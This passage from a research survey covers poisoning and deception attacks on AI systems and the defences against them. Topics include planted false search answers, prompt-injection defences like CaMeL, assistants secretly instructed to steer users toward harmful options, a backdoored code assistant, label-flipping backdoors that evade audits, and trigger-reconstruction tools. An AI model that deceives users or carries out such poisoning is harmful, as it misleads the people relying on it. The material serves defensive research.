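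The wording of users' searches may have helped the planted claim appear. One screenshot shows a search for when Trump died of rabies, and few pages except the planted ones would match that phrase. But AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the claim also came up when users asked whether the president was dead, a question on which there was plenty of accurate news.

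DuckDuckGo corrected the answer, promised updates and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the community because the posts were clearly satire. Most readers would have doubted this story, so it is a better example of how a false claim gets into an answer than of how one deceives people. A false claim about an obscure company would be no harder to plant and much harder to recognise.

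### Separating instructions from data

One defence against hidden instructions is to mark which part of the input comes from the developer or user and which part is only material to read. In a method called StruQ, developers put the two parts in separate channels and train the model to ignore any instructions in the reading material. This stopped nearly all simple attacks with little loss of quality, but attacks that a program had optimised against the model still often worked.

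CaMeL, a 2025 design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, gives a stronger guarantee. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, and a second model, which cannot take actions, reads the untrusted documents. Hidden text therefore cannot add a step to the plan, such as sending an email. CaMeL completed 77% of a standard set of agent tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Developers must also write rules about which data may go where.

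The guarantee covers the system's actions, so it would do little to protect an AI reviewer. The second model still has to read the paper to score it, and hidden praise could influence that score. A simpler precaution for such documents is to give the model an image of each page, which leaves out text that a person couldn't see. This takes more computing and can introduce reading errors.

None of these methods stops ToxicRAG or the rabies story, because neither depends on giving the model an instruction. The false statements are in the documents that the system is designed to read.

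### Comparing sources

To resist false statements, the system needs some way to weigh sources against each other. Park and colleagues report that their agents adopted substantially fewer false claims when they retrieved and compared several documents, but only if a correct document existed. An attacker can also publish the same claim in several places, and the rabies story shows that even one copied article may be enough. For the comparison to be useful, the system has to check whether the sources are independent, which is harder than counting them.

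Another approach is to answer the question from each document separately and then combine the answers, so that one false document affects only one of the answers being combined. Lu and colleagues mention such a system, RobustRAG, but did not test their attack against it. This approach is likely to work worst on questions like those in HotpotQA, which require facts from two passages, because it reads each passage on its own.

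Park and colleagues also told agents to separate claims they could verify from claims they could not. Across five challenges, this reduced adoption of the false claim from 100% to about zero. It worked because the agents had the code and could rely on what it showed. Without such evidence, the instruction can make an agent more cautious but cannot supply the right answer. Park and colleagues recommend passing those cases to a person.

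The safest option is to let the agent consult only established sources. This does little harm when the agent is researching an old flaw such as Log4Shell, because there are plenty of reliable accounts. But established sources may not yet cover a flaw that became public yesterday, so the agent would be least useful when its users most need outside information.

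## Do users notice when a model misleads them?

A wrong label does harm only if someone acts on it. The last safeguard is often a person, such as a radiologist who can overrule a model or a programmer who can rewrite bad code. In experiments, this safeguard is often weak because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice over one's own judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the concept of automation bias to aviation research.

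Most of these experiments did not involve an attack. Researchers gave people wrong outputs, or used a working model's ordinary mistakes, and measured how often people accepted them. The results show how much people rely on wrong advice, but not how easily an attacker could produce it. Only the study of programmers described below used a poisoned model.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Radiologists grade mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where higher categories generally mean cancer is more likely. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

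| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was correct (%) | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The effect sizes were very large (r between 0.93 and 0.97, where 1 is the maximum). When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade more than half the time. But every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone, and part of the gap may come from correct suggestions raising accuracy.

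Later studies confirm that wrong advice misleads inexperienced readers, but their results differ on how well experience protects against it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI system's recommendations by one category. When the radiologists saw the advice before deciding, they followed 36.1% of the altered recommendations. The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced and 30.0% for the most experienced, but each group had only two people.

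In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the wrongly flagged scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 trainee radiologists on 15 invented written cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was correct for half the trainees and wrong for the other half. Trainees in their first three years chose the correct next step 77.3% of the time with correct estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. For more advanced trainees, the figures were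 90.7% and 89.3%.

The advanced trainees clearly noticed the errors. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the junior trainees. The errors were easier to spot than a shift of one category, because the wrong estimates were at least 33 percentage points from the right ones and the findings were already written out. Experience probably helps most when the evidence plainly contradicts the advice.

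Long experience did not stop readers from being misled by a commercial AI product. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with the AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze slightly less often on these cases when using the AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47.

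Readers did better with the AI's help on 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly flagged, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which the AI's highest suspicion score was 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. The readers may instead have become less inclined to recall women in the second round, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms. The study can't rule this out because it had no group that read the cases twice without AI.

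### Explanations for false headlines

Language models can back up a wrong label with reasons. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) recruited 589 people in the United States for *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw AI feedback that was sometimes wrong, and could then change the rating. Some people saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, now an old model.

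Wrong labels alone raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by another 0.72 points.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They had not planned this comparison, and it favors deceptive explanations if people start out mostly right. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation but down three after a deceptive one, so deceptive explanations could change ratings more even if they are no more convincing.

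People were less easily misled about false headlines when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid, meaning that the label would not follow from it even if every statement in it were true. Their belief in these headlines was 0.35 points lower than when the explanation was valid. Invalid logic made no significant difference for true headlines, so a poor argument could still make people doubt them.

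People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better at resisting the deceptive feedback. People who said they knew a lot about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

An assistant's operator can give it secret instructions without altering the model. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such instructions on 233 people, using GPT-4o. Participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product with hidden subscription costs. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

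The control group had an assistant instructed to help them. A second group's assistant had secret instructions to steer them towards a particular harmful option, and a third group's assistant also had a list of known manipulation tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option, and how many of them mentioned signs of a hidden motive in their comments afterwards.

| Assistant | Purchases: harmful switches (%) | Purchases: suspected a motive (%) | Personal problems: harmful switches (%) | Personal problems: suspected a motive (%) |
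|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3 | 0 | 12.8 | 2.5 |
| Hidden aim | 61.4 | 13.2 | 42.3 | 8.1 |
| Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6 | 28.9 | 41.5 | 9.7 |

The hidden aim had a medium to large effect by the usual convention (Cohen's h = 0.68 for both kinds of decision). The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases (62.3% against 35.8%), but the reported effect size matches the figures in the table.

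The list of tactics did not make the assistant more effective overall, and for purchases it may have made people more suspicious. Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants directly about hidden motives, so more people may have had doubts than mentioned them. Still, over three quarters of the people in each manipulated group called the assistant helpful. The choices were hypothetical, so people might be more careful when spending their own money.

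### Programmers with a poisoned assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested a real poisoning attack on 30 professional developers. The study used CodeGen, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on insecure code. The triggers were ordinary programming terms, such as "sql query", that developers would use in the tasks. Ten developers could ask the model for whole pieces of code, ten had a tool that used it to complete lines as they typed, and ten had no AI tool. Nobody told them that the model was poisoned.

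The table shows the share of each group's solutions that contained a given security flaw. The figures in brackets are the share in which the flaw came from a poisoned suggestion.

| Flaw | No AI tool (%) | Line completion (%) | Whole-code generation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 44.4 | 80 (40) | 100 (90) |
| Weak encryption mode | 11.1 | 30 (30) | 80 (80) |
| Database query open to attack | 90 | 80 (30) | 90 (90) |
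| System command open to attack | 20 | 50 (30) | 70 (70) |

In the database task, nine out of ten developers accepted the poisoned code, but nine out of ten developers without a tool made the same kind of mistake. Counting accepted suggestions therefore overstates the damage. The encryption and system-command tasks are better evidence that the assistant made the code less secure.

These results don't show how much of the harm came from the poisoning, because no group used an untampered version of the assistant. Ordinary coding assistants also suggest insecure code. Oh and colleagues cite a test of GitHub Copilot in which about 40% of 1,689 programs were vulnerable.

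The line-completion tool did less harm partly because many developers copied code from the web, and pasting complete code did not trigger the tool's suggestions. Developers who could request whole programs mostly skimmed the result and checked that it ran. Since the insecure code worked, running it did not reveal the problem.

Twelve of the developers worked in security, but they did no better overall. None of the eight who had an AI tool used a secure encryption key. Most knew about the kinds of flaw involved, and some guessed that the study was about security. One blamed the time limit, saying "I'm so rushed to finish the solution". The tasks weren't part of their real jobs, so they may have taken less care than usual.

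### Do warnings and second opinions help?

A general warning may do little to protect users from misleading output. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound specialists, cites an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, according to an article by RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, but this remedy was untested. The trainees studied by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues saw a percentage for every case, and wrong percentages misled the junior ones. The product that Taib and colleagues tested displayed only regions scoring at least 10, so a cancer it missed might have no score for a reader to question. An attacker can also falsify the scores, as in the calibration attacks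 described earlier.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to ask people to decide before they see the advice. In the Milan experiment, radiologists who had already read the mammogram changed a correct answer to match the altered advice in 33.9% of cases, hardly better than the 36.1% who followed it when they saw it first. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because some who saw the advice first might have made the same mistake without it. Filippo Pesapane, who led the experiment, still recommends reading first and, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, calls it the cheapest protection available.

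Users may miss a misleading output partly because they can accept the model's advice without looking again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees read mammograms and then saw the AI's opinion. When they changed their confidence but not their answer, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

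Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on food choices that limited access to the AI's recommendations so that people had to think for themselves. This significantly reduced over-reliance, but people found it more demanding, which could put them off using such a system. In another experiment, people spotted flawed logic better when an AI system asked them questions than when it gave them correct explanations.

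Heat maps produced the largest improvement in the Milan experiment, reducing the share of altered recommendations that radiologists followed from 36.1% to 17.8%. The radiologists didn't become too suspicious of correct advice. Their accuracy on cases with unaltered recommendations was 90.1%, compared with 86.2% without AI. However, they always used the heat maps in the last of three rounds, so practice may explain part of the gain.

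The researchers altered the recommendations, but the heat maps apparently still came from the original model, so a mismatch between the two could have alerted the radiologists. Noppel and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls training can falsify both. Even unaltered explanations don't always help. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with a biased model and 63.9% when it also explained its predictions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

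Teaching people to ignore AI would also deprive them of its benefits. In a separate article, RSNA reports that AI support made breast cancer detection more accurate overall in a study of 12 radiologists and 150 women.

A second opinion can keep that benefit if the two readers work independently. Brancato, Magni and colleagues (2025), in *AI-supported approaches for mammography single and double reading*, simulated a system in which AI served as the second reader. It found a significantly larger share of cancers without significantly more false alarms. They did not test a tampered model, but a radiologist who never sees the AI's answer can't be swayed by it. If the two readers disagree, though, a wrong answer from the AI could still influence whoever decides between them.

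## Can tampered labels be found before training?

A developer's test labels may contain the same tampering as the training labels if both come from the same supplier, as in the ShrinkBox attack on box sizes. A high test score then shows only that the training and test labels are consistent with each other.

Kegelmeyer (2017), in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, demonstrated this at Sandia National Laboratories with 500 training records from product inspections, each labelled "pass" or "fail". Kegelmeyer trained a group of decision trees that vote on each product, then estimated the group's accuracy by cross-validation and measured its real accuracy on separate test data. Cross-validation splits the training data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others.

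When labels were flipped at random, the model's real accuracy stayed high until nearly 200 of the 500 were wrong. But its cross-validated accuracy fell steadily, because a random wrong label conflicts with the labels of similar products. A developer who saw only the cross-validated accuracy might discard a model that worked well.

Kegelmeyer then grouped similar products into clusters and flipped every label in one cluster before moving on to the next. After 100 flips the real accuracy was about 60%, but cross-validation still estimated it at about 90%. Whenever cross-validation held back a mislabelled product, the model had already been trained on similar products with the same wrong label, so it predicted that label and the test counted the prediction as correct. In the abstract of a talk on this research, *Adversarial Label Tampering in Machine Learning*, Kegelmeyer calls cross-validation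 "actually deceptive" under tampering.

The attacker in this example changed a fifth of the labels, and testing the model on a few hundred products labelled by someone else would have revealed the damage. That test would miss a backdoor because the products would not contain its trigger. To find that kind of tampering before training, a developer has to examine the training labels.

### Honest mistakes in the background

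Any search for tampered labels also turns up honest mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such mistakes in the test sets of ten widely used collections. They used Confident Learning, a method that flags labels to which a model assigns low probability, and then showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

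On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.83% for ImageNet and 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. These figures are minimums because nobody checked the labels the program did not flag.

A long list of wrong labels is not evidence of an attacker, because honest mistakes can outnumber planted ones. FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack described earlier, adds 1,000 or 1,500 wrong labels to CIFAR-10's training set, which contains about 270 honest mistakes if its error rate matches the test set's. A dataset of the same size with ImageNet's error rate would contain about 2,900 honest mistakes, roughly twice as many as the larger attack adds.

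Many flagged labels are correct. The crowd workers confirmed that 51% of them were errors on average, but only 54 of 275 on CIFAR-10. Some of the false alarms were unusual pictures, such as a runway seen from inside an aeroplane or a close-up of part of a sewing machine. A developer who deletes every flagged example loses some of these rare but useful pictures.

### How a label audit works

A label audit scores training examples by how suspicious their labels are. In their October 2026 study of FLIP, Dey and Islam divide an audit into three choices: a feature space, a score and a deletion rule.

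Features are the numbers a network computes from a picture before choosing a class. Pictures with similar features lie close together in feature space, and which pictures count as similar depends on the network's training.

The simplest score compares a picture's label with those of its $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(i)} \mathbf{1}\big[\tilde z_j \neq \tilde z_i\big]$$

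Here $\tilde z_i$ is the label supplied for picture $i$, and $N_k(i)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. If a picture of a truck is labelled "deer" and 17 of its 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, its score is 17/20 = 0.85. One possible rule deletes every picture that scores above 0.5, that is, every picture whose label differs from those of most of its neighbours.

With 20 neighbours the score can take only 21 values, so there are many ties. In one of Dey and Islam's tests, 396 pictures had the maximum score of 1. A finer score compares each picture with the average features of every class:

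$$p(i) = \max_{c}\,\langle u_i, \mu_c\rangle - \langle u_i, \mu_{\tilde z_i}\rangle$$

In this formula, $u_i$ is the picture's list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and the angle brackets denote similarity. The score is zero if the picture is most similar to its own class's average, and grows as another class's average fits better. Tampered pictures distort the averages, so Dey and Islam also tried recomputing each class's average without the 20% of its pictures farthest from the first average.

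Confident Learning uses predicted probabilities instead of distances. The user obtains them by cross-validation, so each example's probabilities come from a model that wasn't trained on that example. The program uses them to estimate how often each true class has received each label, and from that the total number of errors. If the estimate is 500, it flags the 500 examples whose given label has a probability furthest below that of the most likely alternative. The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, as when annotators confuse tigers with cheetahs. An attacker who chooses particular pictures to mislabel violates that assumption.

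SPECTRE, a method from 2021, looks for a group of pictures that does not belong in its class. It normally works on the features of a model already trained on the suspect labels, so it requires one round of training before the real one. For each class it estimates the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ in a way that a small number of odd pictures cannot shift much, and rescales the features:

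$$\tilde u_i = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(u_i - \hat\mu), \qquad s_i = (v^{\top}\tilde u_i)^2$$

After rescaling, untampered pictures should vary by about the same amount in every direction. A tampered group stretches the data in some direction $v$, and pictures far along it get a high score $s_i$. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) analyses this limiting case, in which the score uses a single direction. The general score combines several directions and gives the most weight to the most stretched ones.

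SPECTRE requires an estimate of the share of training examples that are poisoned, which the user rarely knows. It then removes 1.5 times the estimated share, according to *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (2024). *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against a backdoor in small synthetic training sets. It worked well in some cases but failed to separate poisoned from clean examples in a CIFAR-10 test.

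### Features that have never seen the labels

Dey and Islam tested these audits on FLIP with 1,500 flipped labels, or 3% of CIFAR-10's training set. They kept the attack and the score the same and changed only the feature space. When the attacker wanted dogs labelled "cat", the 20-neighbour score computed on the features of a model trained on the tampered labels had an AUROC of 0.546, barely better than chance.

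The same score reached 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image network that its developers trained without labels. DINOv2 could simply produce better features, so Dey and Islam also trained the first network again with the same design and pictures but correct labels. The score then reached 0.995, so the network's design was evidently not the problem. A model trained to call certain dogs "cat" learns features that place them among the cats, where the false labels look normal. A real user could not repeat the 0.995 test because it requires correct labels, and a user who had those would not need an audit.

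The tampered model's loss, a common way to look for bad labels that takes little compute, did somewhat better than its features, with an AUROC of 0.757 on the dogs. But catching 90% of the flipped labels with this score would also mean deleting 29,393 correctly labelled pictures, compared with 2,082 for the trimmed class-average score on DINOv2's features.

Not every method works better with features from a model that hasn't learned the backdoor. Activation clustering, which splits each class into two groups without comparing pictures with their labels, had an AUROC of 0.903 within the "cat" class on the tampered model's features but 0.122 on DINOv2's. The method needs the tampered pictures to form a separate cluster, which happens only in a model that has learned the backdoor.

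### What the audits delete, and what survives

Jha and colleagues recommended SPECTRE as a defence against FLIP. Dey and Islam closely reproduced SPECTRE's protection, then compared its drawbacks with those of the trimmed class-average score on DINOv2's features. After each audit, they deleted the suspicious pictures and trained a new model on the rest. The table gives averages over three training runs.

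| Attack | Audit | Pictures deleted | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to "deer" | None | 0 | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| Truck to "deer" | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
| Truck to "deer" | Class average | 2,981 | 92.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog to "cat" | None | 0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Dog to "cat" | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Dog to "cat" | Class average | 2,728 | 91.9 | 24.3 |

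For the trucks, SPECTRE worked by deleting 20% of every class. The class-average audit deleted 6% of the training set, left less of the attack and produced a more accurate model. That model's clean accuracy was within half a point of the 92.6% reached by a model trained on correct labels. SPECTRE has to search every class because the user does not know which one the attacker targeted. When Dey and Islam gave it the target class, it became roughly as efficient as the class-average audit on the dogs.

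The audit on DINOv2's features is also faster. Computing the features took about 8% as long as training the model once. SPECTRE needs a fully trained model before it can score anything, so the whole process takes about as long as two training runs, compared with 1.08 for the DINOv2 audit.

The class-average audit left attack success rates of 24.3% to 24.6% on three harder class pairs: dogs labelled "cat", cats labelled "dog" and cars labelled "truck".

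An attacker can hide more false labels when the original and target classes are similar. Dey and Islam counted how many pictures of the original class could take the target label and still have a neighbour score of 0.5 or less. They found no trucks that could be labelled "deer" this way, but 72 cars that could be labelled "truck", 82 cats that could be labelled "dog" and 265 dogs that could be labelled "cat". The count did not predict how much of the attack would survive, since the result was almost the same for the last three pairs. A count of zero may mean that an audit will work, but they trained models for only one of the 29 such pairs. A user also cannot compute the count on suspect data, because it requires correct labels.

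### When a better detection score leaves a worse model

Researchers commonly compare audits by AUROC, but on dogs labelled "cat", the audit with the higher AUROC protected the model less. Confident Learning, run on DINOv2's features, had an AUROC of 0.959, and the trimmed class-average score had 0.951. When each audit deleted 2,728 pictures before training, the attack success rate was 67.3% with Confident Learning and 25.7% with the trimmed class-average score.

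AUROC averages over the whole ranking, whereas deletion affects only the top of it. With 48,500 correctly labelled pictures, an AUROC of 0.959 means that, on average, about 2,000 clean pictures rank above each tampered one. An audit can get this score by ranking most tampered pictures near the top and a few very far down, in which case deletion removes most of the attack. But deletion would remove hardly any of it if the audit got the same score by ranking nearly all the tampered pictures just below the deletion cutoff.

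Dey and Islam also found smaller reversals. A finer version of the neighbour score had a better AUROC on both trucks and dogs but left attack success rates about three points higher. These differences are close in size to the variation between training runs, so the comparison with Confident Learning is much stronger evidence.

The ranking of audits also changed when the attacker knew which audit the user would run. Dey and Islam had the attacker choose only flips that would get low scores from that audit. When the flips were chosen to evade the class-average score, it found 1.4% of the dogs with flipped labels, while the neighbour score found 58.5%. The neighbour score is also harder to evade. At the same level of caution, the attacker could find only five flips that it would miss, compared with 579 that the class-average score would miss.

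To evade the audit, the attacker had to give up most of the backdoor's strength. Even without an audit, the evasive attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary attack. When the audits deleted 5% of the data, success rates fell by only another four or five points, to between about 14% and 24%. A more capable attacker might do better, because this one could choose which pictures to relabel but could not redesign the labels to evade the audit.

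All of these results come from CIFAR-10, one network design, one trigger and four class pairs. DINOv2 also suits this test unusually well. It was trained on web pictures that resemble CIFAR-10's, and a simple neighbour vote on its features classifies the collection with 96.3% accuracy. Its features may describe medical scans or satellite pictures much less well, so similar objects might not end up close together. This kind of audit would also find little in a clean-label attack, whose labels are correct.

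### Guarantees from a vote

An audit that stops current attacks may fail against new ones. A certified defence guarantees that flipping up to a certain number of labels cannot change a given answer, whatever method the attacker uses. Levine and Feizi (2020) obtained such a guarantee in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by limiting how much one wrong label can affect the model.

One defense sorts the training pictures by their pixel values and deals them into separate groups. The sorting doesn't use the labels, so changing a label cannot move a picture to another group. The defense then trains one model on the labels of each group, and the models vote on every new picture. One flipped label affects only one model, so it can change at most one vote.

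Suppose 150 models vote "truck" and 60 vote "deer". If the attacker turns one "truck" vote into a "deer" vote, the lead of 90 shrinks by two. After 44 such changes "truck" still leads by 106 to 104. A 45th produces a tie at 105, which the system settles by a fixed order of the classes. The answer "truck" therefore survives any 44 flips. In general, the number of flips that class $c$ is certain to survive is

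$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$, the brackets mean rounding down, and the extra 1 accounts for ties that the other class would win.

The same reasoning applies when a user's labels may already have been tampered with. If no more than 44 of the labels are false, training on the correct labels would also have produced "truck". That answer may still be wrong, since even models trained on perfect labels make mistakes.

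Voting also protects against backdoors, with a similar qualification. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it protects pictures with a trigger as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

More groups allow a larger lead but leave fewer labels for each model. Levine and Feizi reduced this problem by first learning features from all the pictures without using their labels, which is safe if the attacker can change only labels. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of flipped labels at which half of the test pictures are still certain to get the correct label.

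| Groups | Average accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Flips survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 89.06 | 90.89 | 25 |
| 250 | 86.25 | 90.33 | 124 |
| 1,000 | 75.83 | 89.02 | 392 |

Increasing the number of groups from 50 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On German traffic signs, 400 groups gave a guarantee against 176 flipped labels, with 95.80% accuracy.

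A guarantee against 392 flips would protect many pictures from FLIP with 300 flips, but not from the much stronger attack with 1,000. With 1,000 groups, no guarantee can exceed 500 flips, because that many changed votes would overturn even a unanimous result. A contractor who labels the whole collection could easily change more than 500 labels. The proof does not rule out an attack that large, though the attack might still fail.

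The guarantee becomes much weaker if the attacker can also add or change pictures. The shared features are then no longer trustworthy, so each model has to learn from its own group alone. On CIFAR-10, the method with 50 groups tolerated nine added or removed pictures, and accuracy fell to 70.16%.

### Guarantees from random labels

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the labels so that each one matters less. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) imagine training a huge number of models, each on a copy of the data in which every label is flipped with probability $q$, and taking the answer that most of the models give. A few flips by an attacker make little difference among so many random ones, so a large majority is hard to overturn.

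For two classes, if a share $p$ of the models gives the winning answer, that answer survives any $r$ flips for which

$$r \le \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\big(\frac{q}{1-q}\big)}$$

With a 99% majority, the formula guarantees the prediction against four label flips when $q = 0.3$ and against none when $q = 0.1$. More noise therefore gives a stronger guarantee for a given majority, but it also makes the models less accurate and the majority smaller.

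A useful guarantee requires majorities so large that nobody could train enough models to measure them. To survive 175 flips at $q = 0.12$, the losing answer's share of the vote must be below $10^{-230}$. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by using a linear model on fixed features. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they could calculate a limit on the losing share without training any random copies.

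They tested the method on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. For more than 99% of the test pictures, an attacker could change an undefended model's answer by flipping 23 labels or fewer. The smoothed model classified 81.3% of them correctly, with a guarantee that 23 flips would not change the answer. On CIFAR-10, it classified half of the test pictures correctly with the same guarantee for 175 flips.

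Smoothing can reduce accuracy. A smoothed model that separates handwritten ones from sevens was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% without the defence. On all ten digits, Levine and Feizi report that smoothing was less than 60% accurate, while their own voting method was more than 93% accurate and gave a much larger guarantee against tampered labels.

### Guarantees that look inside the model

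The voting guarantee assumes that one flipped label is always enough to change a model's vote, which underestimates the model's robustness if it was trained on thousands of labels. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculate how many flips it would take to switch each model's vote to each of the other classes. They then find the combination of changed votes that would overturn the result with the fewest flips in total.

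With this calculation, a few large groups can do better than many small ones. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, ten groups guaranteed a median of 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 groups, and required training only a hundredth as many models. However, 219 is well below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reached in 2020 with a different kind of model, even though the newer median is slightly easier to achieve because it counts only correctly classified pictures. The more recent work has made guarantees more precise and has produced them with less computation, but it has not beaten the 2020 result.

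Mohgaonkar and colleagues can also certify one model trained on all the data. For two classes written as 1 and −1, the model's answer is the sign of

$$\sum_i \tilde z_i\,Q_i$$

where $Q_i$ measures how similar training picture $i$ is to the new picture. This amounts to a weighted nearest-neighbour vote. Suppose six training pictures contribute 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and −2, for a total of 12. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so flipping the largest leaves a total of 2, and flipping the next largest as well leaves −6. The attacker needs two flips, and the answer is certain to survive any single one.

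The calculation is exact and fast enough to run on CIFAR-10. The method it builds on, published by Sabanayagam and colleagues in 2025, could handle only a few hundred training examples. With the new version, some test pictures kept a guarantee with up to 1,000 flipped labels (2% of the total), twice the limit for a vote among 1,000 models.

The proof is exact only for infinitely wide neural networks. For real networks, it is an approximation that improves as they get wider. The CIFAR-10 test used a very simple network, with one hidden layer and no non-linear step, on top of features learned without labels. The simple formula requires a setting that limits each label's influence, which can reduce accuracy, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the accuracy as still competitive.

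Similar guarantees now exist for graph neural networks, which classify linked items such as papers in a citation network. An attacker may change the links as well as the labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) presents the first effective guarantees against both kinds of change and reports that its label guarantee works on large graphs.

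## Can tampering be found in a finished model or in its outputs?

Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't get the training data, so they can't run the label audits described above, but they can search the model's weights for signs of a trigger. A customer of an online service can only send inputs and look at the answers, and a driver whose car uses a model sees one output at a time.

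### Reconstructing the trigger

In 2018, Lin and colleagues learned little from looking at weights, but a program can use the weights to work out what a trigger would have to look like. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, does this for image classifiers. Making an untampered model label every picture "speed limit 50" normally requires changing a large part of each picture, but if the model has a sticker backdoor, a change the size of the sticker is enough.

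For each class $t$, the program takes some clean pictures and looks for the smallest change that gives them all the label $t$. It minimises

$$\sum_{x}\mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pixel from the pattern $\delta$. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term is small when the model gives the altered pictures the label $t$, the second measures how much of the picture changes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

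The program then compares the mask sizes and suspects a class whose mask is unusually small:

$$A_t=\frac{\text{median size}-\lVert m_t\rVert_1}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median, and the constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. A score above 2 raises an alarm. If the median mask covers 60 pixels, with a MAD of 8, and the mask for "speed limit 50" covers 9, that mask's score is 51/11.9, or about 4.3.

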